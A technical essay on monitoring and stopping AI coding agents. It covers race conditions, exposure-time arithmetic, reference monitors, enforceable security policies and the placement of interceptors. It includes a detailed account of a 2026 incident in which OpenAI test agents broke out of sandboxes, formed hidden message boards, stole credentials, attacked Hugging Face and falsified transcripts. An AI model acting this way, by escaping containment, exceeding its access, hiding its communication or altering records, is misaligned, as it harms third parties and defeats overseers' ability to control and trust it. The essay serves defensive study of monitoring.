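Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. The pages changed while the agents were deciding what to do. All ten agents made mistakes as a result.

Seven of the ten agents clicked at a position on the screen, so when an advertisement or pop-up appeared there, they clicked on that instead. The other three referred to the button or link itself and were not misled when it moved. Like a file descriptor, a direct reference keeps pointing to the same item, but it does not help if the item's meaning changes. All ten agents failed when a price changed or a one-time code expired. For example, an agent told to buy a ticket for $600 or less could see a price of $500 and complete the purchase after the price had risen to $700.

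Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. Their software recorded changes to the page while the model was generating its next action, and cancelled the action if it found any. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. Each case ran ten times, and a single mistake counted as a failure. A written instruction to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

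The check reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. To see what this means in practice, suppose that a page changes at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of a change during a gap of *w* seconds is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*w*/60),

which is about 15% for 10 seconds and 0.2% for 0.13 seconds. Over 500 actions, though, the chance that at least one change falls into the shorter gap is about two in three. Not every change would cause harm, but an agent that works for hours gives even a small gap many chances to matter.

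Jiang and colleagues therefore propose that browsers offer a way to briefly freeze part of a page, or to carry out an action only if a stated condition still holds. Browsers currently have no general feature like this for agents.

### Races that an interceptor can remove

An interceptor, which can refuse an action before it happens, can remove races on the agent's own machine if its designers apply the remedies above correctly. Removing races over data held elsewhere requires support from the system that holds the data.

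| What changes after the check | What a correct interceptor can do | What a watcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| The file that a name refers to | Remove the race by checking the file that the kernel has already found | Report the access afterwards |
| The arguments of a system call | Remove the race by checking in the kernel, or by making the call from its own copy | Report the call afterwards |
| A command that the user has approved | Remove the race by running only the stored command, together with fixed copies of any scripts it uses | Report what ran |
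| The contents of an approved file | Remove the race by freezing the file or supplying a copy | Report the change, if it receives an event |
| A remote database, web page or tool | Shorten the gap, but not remove it without help from the remote system | Usually nothing, because the change happens on another machine |

The watcher's response also races against the agent's next action. Faster software improves the watcher's chances but cannot remove the race, because the agent's process keeps running while the watcher selects a response.

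## The time from a harmful act to an alarm and a stop

How much an agent can do before a watcher's response takes effect depends on the exposure time, which has three parts:

exposure time = detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay

The detection delay lasts from the harmful act until the alarm. It includes any time the record of the act spends in a queue and the time the monitor takes to judge it. The decision delay lasts from the alarm until a person or program decides to stop the agent. The stopping delay lasts from that decision until the agent can no longer act.

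Suppose the agent in the running example deletes the database table just after the developer's meeting begins. A monitor reads the database server's log once a minute and sends the developer an alarm. The developer sees the alarm 40 minutes later and spends five minutes finding out whether a colleague deleted the table on purpose. Ending the agent's session then takes a few seconds. The exposure time is about 46 minutes, of which 45 are decision delay. A monitor that read the log every second would shorten the exposure time by less than a minute.

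### How much an agent can do in the meantime

If an agent takes one action every two seconds, the number of actions it can complete before the stop is half the exposure time in seconds:

| Exposure time | Actions |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | about 17 |
| 30 minutes | 900 |
| 152 minutes | 4,560 |

The first two times are OpenAI's own 2026 figures for carrying out a stop and for investigating a serious alarm. The third is close to the time in a real case. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox in September 2026.

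The two-second figure is an assumption. A model may take much longer between actions, but a single action can also start a script that makes thousands of changes. The case Fadilpašić reported involved about 480 deletions a second. At that rate, an agent would delete 16,800 files in 35 seconds.

Counting actions is also misleading when a single action does all the damage. Suppose the agent uploads the error log containing the cloud key in 0.2 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm one second after the upload begins. The key reaches the outside server 0.8 seconds before the alarm, so even an instant decision and stop would come too late, as they would have for the PocketOS database.

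A fast alarm is still useful after a key leaks because the company can revoke it sooner. In that case, the period that matters ends when the key stops working, which may be long after the agent has stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident as a record of monitoring

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline detailed enough to measure some of the delays.

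The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They could run shell commands and Python programs, much as coding agents do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

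#### Early signs and the first response

The first signs came from training runs, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The first message, on May 12, asked for a missing file. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both around then.

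On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the research network for open services. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

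In this case the monitor worked, taking about a day at most to detect the problem. The decision left the agents with administrator rights for another eight days. A cybersecurity test is meant to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, which probably made the alarm harder to interpret.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Another alarm followed on July 5, and this time the staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

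According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. The team that made the observations in May and the staff who handled the June alarm did know about it. Part of the delay therefore arose inside the company, after people had seen the warning signs.

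#### The intrusion

Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on July 8 and had a new message board that afternoon. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with the others.

At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face server. By 05:04, credentials from Hugging Face's internal systems were on the message board, where other agents could use them. Those 26 minutes are less than the half-hour OpenAI now gives its staff to investigate a serious alarm.

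That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access on several groups of machines. By the end of July 13, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or about one every six or seven seconds. These figures are approximate because the researchers relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

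If each of the 700 agents took one action every two seconds, together they would complete about 12,250 actions during a 35-second delay.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm during the intrusion. Activity fell after many of the runs ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why so many ended at once. Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

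#### The alarm on July 19

The alarm that eventually led to a shutdown concerned a different set of actions, directed at OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's timeline for that day includes the following events, in UTC:

- **12:03:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory.
- **14:43:** Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for parts of the monitoring tool itself.
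- **15:59:** Agents gain full control of one of the underlying machines.
- **16:48:** An agent creates a new administrator account on Artifactory.
- **17:37:** Staff begin to stop the active ExploitGym runs.

Deciding and preparing to stop took 5 hours and 34 minutes. At one action every two seconds, a single agent could complete about 10,000 actions in that time. The most serious events on the list all happened after the alarm, so a quicker response could have prevented them.

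Accounts and programs that agents had created remained after the runs stopped. Staff deleted the new administrator account more than seven hours later, at 00:55 on July 20. In the first hours of that day, they also removed 21 other accounts that agents had created, ended six sets of programs that agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By then, they had blocked new ExploitGym runs.

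On July 20, nine days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's settings, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that its agents might be responsible for the intrusion there. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. To stop a model, a company therefore needs an accurate list of everywhere the model is running.

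### Preventive controls failed as well

The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet even if nobody was watching. OpenAI had tested them, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in Artifactory, software that the sandboxes allowed them to use. The repairs of July 5 and 6 kept agents off the internet for less than two days. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out by another route.

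The incident is therefore poor evidence that prevention is more reliable than monitoring. Both failed, and some of OpenAI's safeguards of each kind were not running. One of the inactive safeguards was auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before they run. OpenAI later tested it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI has since redesigned both its sandboxes and its monitoring.

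### Would the new monitoring have given enough warning?

OpenAI also uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program examines a model's written reasoning along with its actions. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

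Agents regained internet access 76 hours before the first disclosure at Hugging Face, and the new message board appeared 60 hours before it. A monitor could therefore have missed the first day of this activity and still given a day's warning. The agents also often described their actions plainly. One wrote that the group was attacking another company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised.

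However, OpenAI made this judgement when it already knew what to look for. In its review of the incident, it improved its monitors' ability to find the same kinds of behaviour. If the deployed system includes these improvements, a test on the July records shows how well it recognises a known case, but shows less about how well it would detect a new one. OpenAI gave no false alarm rate with the claim, which matters because staff who receive many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims because this was outside the scope of their work.

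The claim also covers only the alarm, not the decision to stop the run. OpenAI's staff received an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, and decided to let the run continue. More than a day's warning would have prevented the intrusion only if the staff had stopped the run this time.

### The 30-minute rule

On June 27, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI responded partly by making a pause the default after the most serious alarms. Staff who receive one have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

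OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the alarm takes all 30 minutes, staff use the full half-hour they have after it, and the stop takes another 35 seconds, the agent can keep acting for just over an hour, enough for about 1,800 actions at one every two seconds. The technical report counts the first 30 minutes from when the activity is "surfaced", so any time before a monitor first notices it would be extra.

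If staff had treated the 12:03 alarm on July 19 as serious and paused the runs within half an hour under the rule, the agents would have stopped about two hours before they read the stored secrets. The same rule would not have kept Hugging Face's credentials off the message board on July 11 if the first alarm had come when the server disclosed its settings.

#### Why the alarm itself takes time

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the later stages as a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and then a human response. The fast detectors can cover everything, so the slower, more expensive stages handle only the cases passed on to them. Each stage may reduce false alarms, but it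 also adds to the detection delay.

Some harmful behaviour becomes recognisable only over several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff observed failures that existing tests had not covered and paused access to the model. They added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Such monitoring can find patterns that checks of single actions would miss, but only after part of the pattern has happened.

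#### A rule depends on people and on a working stop

OpenAI published the 30-minute rule on August 26. On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and the agent that Stan described ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an emergency stop also failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

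A time limit for staff does little if the mechanism they rely on does not work, or if they are asleep or busy with another alarm. OpenAI has said it is building a system to end tests automatically when staff do not respond soon enough, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automatic shutdown would remove most of the delay while staff decide what to do, but every false alarm rated severe would interrupt someone's work.

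### Control Room

In autumn 2026, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, such as a training run or a test.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's announcement, describes how a stop works:

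1. A monitor finds a problem. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

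A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time. Until it updates that copy, a stopped job may still appear to have permission. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

Control Room is itself a check that comes before an action, since the agent needs new output from the model to choose its next step. After-the-fact monitoring raises the alarm, and an interceptor carries out the stop. Staff can then prevent the agent from making further decisions without first finding and ending every one of its processes.

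If the agent has already started a script that deletes files, refusing the model's next output does not stop the script. It also does not remove an account the agent created or revoke a key it sent out. So a company also needs a way to end running programs, cut network connections and cancel credentials. The clean-up on July 20 involved all three.

#### What happens when Control Room fails

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning it refuses all requests for model output from the jobs Control Room covers until Control Room is working again. If a fanotify watcher crashes, the kernel instead lets waiting requests through.

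Failing closed prevents an agent from keeping itself running by disabling the stop mechanism, as long as the software enforcing the refusal still works. But it also means that a fault in one central service can interrupt a large amount of legitimate research. OpenAI evidently considers this acceptable for its most capable models. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all research jobs that involve those models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

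A company that runs a coding agent could use the same design on a smaller scale. The harness would need permission from a separate service before each request to the model, and would stop if it received a refusal or no answer. The service would have to run outside the agent's sandbox, with credentials the agent cannot access.

### When no alarm sounds

A 35-second stop is useful only if something triggers it. Let *q* be the chance that a monitor never raises an alarm about a harmful run. If *N*₁ is the number of actions the agent completes when the alarm works, and *N*₂ the number it completes if the run continues to its normal end, the average is

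*N* = (1 − *q*) × *N*₁ + *q* × *N*₂.

Suppose that the monitor misses 5% of harmful runs, and that a run without an alarm lasts another ten hours. At one action every two seconds, *N*₂ is 18,000. The missed runs then add 900 actions to the average, however quickly the company responds to the others:

| Exposure time when the alarm works | Actions when the alarm works | Average, including missed runs |
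|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | about 17 | about 917 |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 1,755 |
| 152 minutes | 4,560 | 5,232 |

In the first row, missed runs account for about 98% of the average. Making the stop instant would lower it by only about 17 actions, while halving the share of missed runs would lower it by about 450. A company that can already stop an agent within seconds should therefore put most of its effort into catching more harmful runs.

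A long series of harmful acts gives a monitor more chances to detect one. If it has an independent 20% chance of detecting each act, it will miss 20 acts in a row with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Real errors are rarely independent, though, because a monitor that doesn't recognise one kind of act may miss it every time. If the harm comes from a single irreversible act, the monitor has only one chance to detect it.

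Gaps in coverage also cause missed alarms. The chain-of-thought monitors could not have reported the July intrusion, because they were not running on those tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

Even a running monitor depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. A company that relies on such logs should keep them where the agent has no write access.

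## Reference monitors and what complete mediation guarantees

Better staffing and software could have shortened most of the delays in OpenAI's July incident. After-the-fact monitoring has other limits that remain no matter how fast the monitor is, because it checks each action only after it happens. Computer scientists worked out these limits while studying mechanisms that check every access before it happens.

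### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports how a panel of experts proposed to make this safe. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on the machine, which is much the same access a coding agent has.

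The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permissions. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the running example, the agent's row might let it read and write project files and read logs, but not access the customer database.

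Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. The computer must always invoke it.
2. It must be tamperproof.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Unless the mechanism meets the third requirement, nobody can know whether it always works correctly. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this check switched off. Anderson argues that any software exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamperproof and verifiable. With its supporting software, GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

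The Linux kernel is many times larger. A Linux security module may apply a short list of rules, but it depends on the rest of the kernel, so it meets the third requirement poorly.

Testing cannot replace verification. Anderson writes that if a team of experts tries to break into a system and fails, this shows only that its security is unknown. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes before its agents found the weaknesses in Artifactory.

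### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned Anderson's first requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The checks must also run during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers may be tempted to switch them off. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. For a coding agent, that means tracing a request back to the agent even when it comes from a program that one of the agent's scripts started.

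Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The same risk arises when AgentBouncer reuses its model's decisions for the rest of a run.

They also recommend listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. An omission from that list makes the system refuse a legitimate request, and somebody soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions allows a harmful request, which may go unnoticed.

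Saltzer and Schroeder also considered an early form of after-the-fact monitoring called compromise recording, in which a system reliably records that a leak has happened instead of preventing every leak. For example, an army that knows its battle plan has leaked can draw up a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that computer systems rarely used compromise recording, because a clever attacker can undo the damage that would reveal the break-in and erase the stored records. The approach suits a leaked cloud key fairly well, but only if the record survives and somebody reads it in time.

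### What goes wrong when a requirement fails

Suppose that the company in the running example sets up a monitor to refuse any command that deletes a database table.

If the monitor checks only the commands the agent issues directly, it does not provide complete mediation. The agent might run one of the project's own scripts to reset the test data, and the script might delete a database table. The monitor would have blocked the deletion, but it never received the request.

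The second requirement fails if the monitor keeps its rules in the project folder, where the agent can change them without attacking the monitor. While looking for the fault, the agent might restore all the project's settings to last month's version, from before the company added the rule. The monitor would still check every command, but against the old rules.

A monitor can also be tamperproof and check every command, but rely on a large program to identify commands that delete tables. If that program misreads one unusual kind of command, the company may not find out until a table is missing. A smaller set of rules is easier to verify. *Tether* (2026) describes an agent monitor with a 24-rule policy and uses machine-checked proofs to test whether the policy could lead to a forbidden state.

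A monitor that meets all three requirements guarantees that every access follows the policy, but not that the policy is right. If the policy lets the agent write to any source file, the monitor will let it overwrite the wrong one. Anderson's approach assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that the hardware works.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce by halting a program

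Even with complete mediation, a reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors, including reference monitors and firewalls, that observe a program step by step and halt it when it is about to violate a policy. The paper shows that these monitors can enforce a policy only if it is a safety property, which means roughly that some specified bad thing never happens.

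The argument has three parts:

- The monitor observes one run of the program, so the policy has to classify each run as compliant or not without reference to other runs.
- The monitor does not know what the program will do next. If a run has already broken the policy, the monitor cannot let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might stop before it takes them.
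- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

To write this as a formula, let *P* be the set of runs that comply with the policy. Let σ be any run, σᵢ its first *i* steps, and σᵢτ those steps followed by some continuation τ. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σᵢτ ∉ *P*.

A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can comply. "The agent never deletes a customer table" is a safety property because once the agent has deleted such a table, nothing it does next can undo the violation.

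"The agent eventually removes its temporary files" is not a safety property, because the agent could always remove them later, so a monitor can never detect that the run has failed. Adding a limit of 100 actions makes it a safety property, which the monitor can enforce by halting the agent before it takes another action. The temporary files would still be there, though, because halting an agent can only prevent it from acting.

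A limit in seconds is harder to enforce. "Nobody may wait more than ten seconds for access to the database" is a safety property, but halting the program would not prevent a violation because a monitor cannot stop the clock. Schneider's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to stop whatever would complete the violation.

#### No sending after reading a secret

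Schneider represents an enforceable policy as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them as the program acts. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. For the agent in the running example, the policy could be "no sending after reading a secret", which needs two states:

| Current state | The agent asks to read a secret | The agent asks to send data out | The agent asks for anything else |
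|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read (the starting state) | Allow, and move to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Halt the agent | Allow |

The monitor consults the table before each action. It lets the agent open the error log that contains the cloud key, and changes state. When the agent then tries to upload the log, the monitor halts it, so the key stays inside the company. The monitor does not need to inspect the upload or guess why the agent attempted it.

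The automaton is small enough to verify by hand, but someone still has to define "secret" and "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition must include them all. The definition also needs an exception for a coding agent whose model runs on another company's servers. The harness sends that model the contents of each file the agent reads, so a literal version of the policy would halt the agent as soon as it had read the log.

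The policy is stricter than the company needs. After reading the log, the agent could not download a missing software package, because a download begins with an outgoing request. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter safety policy in place of the intended one, but it will then stop runs that would have done no harm, and in the extreme case it will allow nothing.

### A monitor that reacts late

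Schneider's monitor acts before the forbidden step. A reactive watcher detects a step only after it has happened, and the agent may take *k* more steps before the watcher can stop it. If the agent violates the policy at step *h* and the watcher reacts to that step, the agent stops after step *h* + *k*. No later steps can make the run compliant once step *h* has happened, so even a perfect watcher with *k* = 0, which stops the agent before its next step, cannot prevent the violation.

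*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor could have prevented. A monitor that reacts only after the fact can only observe the harmful act itself.

In one of their examples, the policy forbids anyone to log in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can respond to it by blocking logins. A watcher can use the same idea if some recognisable sign comes before the harm. Suppose that the sign appears at step *s*. The agent then stops after step *s* + *k*, and the watcher prevents the harm if

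*h* − *s* > *k*.

Suppose that the agent reads the error log at step 12 and uploads it eight steps later, at step 20. A watcher with *k* = 5 stops the agent after step 17, before it uploads the key, but a watcher with *k* = 10 would stop it after step 22, two steps after the upload.

In effect, this watcher enforces a different policy, which is that the agent takes at most *k* steps after the first sign. This policy is a safety property that a late watcher can enforce. If the sign appears more than *k* steps before the harm in every harmful run, then every run that complies with this policy also complies with the original one. The watcher then prevents the harm as surely as an interceptor would, even though it never refuses an action.

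The best argument for after-the-fact monitoring is that it can give early warning. Many kinds of harm take preparation, especially when an agent has to find credentials or get past other safeguards first. In OpenAI's July incident, for example, the agents were back on the internet more than three days before the first disclosure at Hugging Face.

The condition is harder to meet when the agent works quickly. At one action every two seconds, a 35-second stop gives a *k* of about 17, so the sign has to come at least 18 actions before the harm. If staff also take half an hour to decide, the sign has to come more than 900 actions before. At PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage, a watcher would have had to react to something the agent did earlier, such as finding the credential it used.

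### The price of early warning

An early sign is usually less specific than a late one. For example, very few agents that read an error log go on to leak a key.

Suppose one run in 1,000 would end with a leaked key. The watcher stops every run in which the agent reads a file that contains a key, which happens in all the harmful runs and 5% of the others. In 10,000 runs, the watcher stops all 10 harmful runs and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its stops prevent a leak.

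Now suppose a faster watcher has time to wait for a second sign, a connection to an unfamiliar server, which follows the first in only 0.5% of harmless runs. It still stops the 10 harmful runs but stops only about 50 harmless ones, so about 17% of its stops prevent a leak. A watcher that already reacts in time therefore still benefits from being faster, because it can wait for better evidence.

An experiment with a simulated robot gives an idea of what delay costs. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, had the robot collect treasures on a grid while a simulated child chased it. A safety mechanism replaced any move that might lead to a collision, but received the child's position up to three steps late. To rule out a collision, it had to assume that the child had moved to the worst possible place in the meantime, and so kept the robot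 further away. These are the averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each, for one of the two versions they tested:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A three-step delay made the robot lose 37% of its treasures and led to 34% more interventions. The mechanism could guarantee safety because its designers knew the grid and how far the child could move in one step. Nobody has a model that complete of a coding agent and the computers it uses. An agent with permission to delete tables may be only one command away from deleting one. A watcher that assumed the worst would have to stop the agent before it did any work, which is Schneider's extreme case of a policy that allows nothing.

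In practice, a monitor has to estimate how likely harm is. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a probabilistic model to predict violations. Its tests involved self-driving cars and household robots, where the possible states are easier to list than in software development.

Interceptors that rely on uncertain judgements also stop harmless work. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran an agent through 949 simulated attacks with and without a small language model that could block its tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 with the blocking model, but it stopped 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. The agent's model was also small, so a stronger pair might do better. An after-the-fact monitor that used the same blocking model would raise these false alarms too, and would have to raise even more to make up for its delay.

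Fixed thresholds can also miss a risk that builds up over several steps. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier assigns one message a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%. Lowering the threshold would catch this case but would also block more harmless messages.

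### Monitors that can suppress and insert actions

Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only allow a step or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. To enforce a policy, everything it lets through must comply with that policy, and it must not change the meaning of a run that already complies.

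Suppose the company requires every change to a program file to come with a change to the matching test. This rule is not a safety property, because a run that breaks it by changing the program file can still comply by changing the test afterward. A monitor that can only allow an action or halt the agent has no good choice when the agent asks to change the program file. If it allows the change, the agent may never update the test, but if it halts the agent, it may stop a run that would have complied.

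An edit automaton can wait:

1. The agent asks to change the program file. The monitor suppresses the change, but lets the agent continue as if it had happened.
2. The agent asks to change the test. The sequence of actions now complies with the policy.
3. The monitor inserts both changes, in their original order.

If the agent never updates the test, neither the program file nor the test changes. Database transactions similarly make a group of changes permanent only when the whole group is complete.

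Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether any finite run complies and that doing nothing is compliant. In the notation used above, such a policy satisfies the following condition for every run σ that never ends:

σ ∈ *P* ⇔ σᵢ ∈ *P* for infinitely many *i*.

A compliant run may break the policy for a while, as long as it keeps returning to compliance. Every safety property meets this condition, and so do many policies about transactions.

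The method works only for actions that the monitor can pretend to have carried out. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, an agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue, so the monitor has to send the message and cannot take it back if the agent misuses the reply. Ray similarly argues that a check that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a completed payment. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of suppressing actions and inserting them later to coding agents, by holding uncertain effects until there is more evidence.

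A reactive watcher cannot suppress an action that has already happened, but it can insert one afterwards. If the policy is "a deleted source file must be back within 20 steps", a watcher with a copy of the file and a *k* below 20 can enforce it by restoring the file. This works only if the policy tolerates the loss for a short time and the watcher can reverse the effect, which rules out the leaked key.

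### What no monitor of single runs can enforce

Some policies concern the relationship between different runs. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program's encryption keys must be spread evenly over all possible keys. A single run with one key neither complies with this rule nor breaks it.

Information-flow policies, which limit what outsiders can learn from a program's behavior, have the same difficulty. Suppose the agent runs the project's tests on real customer data and posts "test 7 failed" on a public website. The message reveals that a certain customer is in debt if test 7 fails only in that case, but it reveals nothing about the customer if the test fails whatever the data. The two runs can look identical, with the same files read and the same message sent. They differ in what the agent would have posted if the customer had not been in debt, and a monitor that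 observes only the actual run has no record of that.

This limit applies to interceptors as much as to reactive watchers, and editing the agent's actions does not remove it. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, such as "no sending after reading a secret". Under that policy, an agent that had read customer data could not post any test results, even results that reveal nothing about that data.

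Tools that examine a program's code before it runs can sometimes do better than a reference monitor, because they can reason about all the program's possible runs. A company could use such a tool on a script the agent has written, but it would help much less with the agent itself, whose next action depends on a language model and on whatever text the model has just read.

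## Where a coding agent's actions can be intercepted

A reference monitor protects only the paths that lead through it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) conclude in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that a safeguard's placement determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

An agent's action first appears as a tool call and then as a series of system calls, to which the kernel can apply its own security rules. If the agent works in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), its actions must also cross that machine's boundary to affect the developer's other files. A network proxy, a program that forwards requests to other computers, can check what leaves the machine.

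| Place of the check | What it can examine | What it can refuse | What has to work correctly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The command, the task and the agent's stated reason | The whole command | The harness, and the tools' descriptions | Whatever the launched program does |
| System call | Each operation and some of its arguments | A single operation | The kernel and the checking program | The content of encrypted connections |
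| Kernel security rules | The process, the file or port, and the kind of access | A single operation | The kernel | Content and purpose |
| Virtual machine boundary | Use of shared folders and the network | Access to anything the user has not shared | The software that runs the virtual machine | Everything inside the machine |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | A single request | The proxy, and the rule that sends all traffic through it | Changes to local files |

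### The tool call

When the harness receives a tool call, it has the developer's request, the agent's explanation and the command. No other layer has as much information about what the agent is trying to do. But the text of a command reveals little about what the program it launches will do.

The command `pytest` runs a project's tests, and its text is the same whether or not one of those tests deletes a database table. A check on the text therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The harness could read the test files first, but they may start other programs or load code from elsewhere, so it would have to predict what all of that code does.

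Joos and Pradel tested 85 attacks of this kind, in which harmful code in a project ran when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project. All 85 succeeded against Drift, a defence that compares each tool call with a plan. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to the command's text, stopped 80%, mostly because one of its rules blocks every use of Python. LlamaGuard-Tool, a model that classifies each call as safe or unsafe, stopped 82%, but it also blocked so many harmless calls that the agent completed only one of its 85 programming tasks in runs without an attack.

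A check on tool calls also depends on each tool name referring to the right program. Pirch and colleagues recommend fixing the list of tools in advance so that nothing can replace a trusted tool later.

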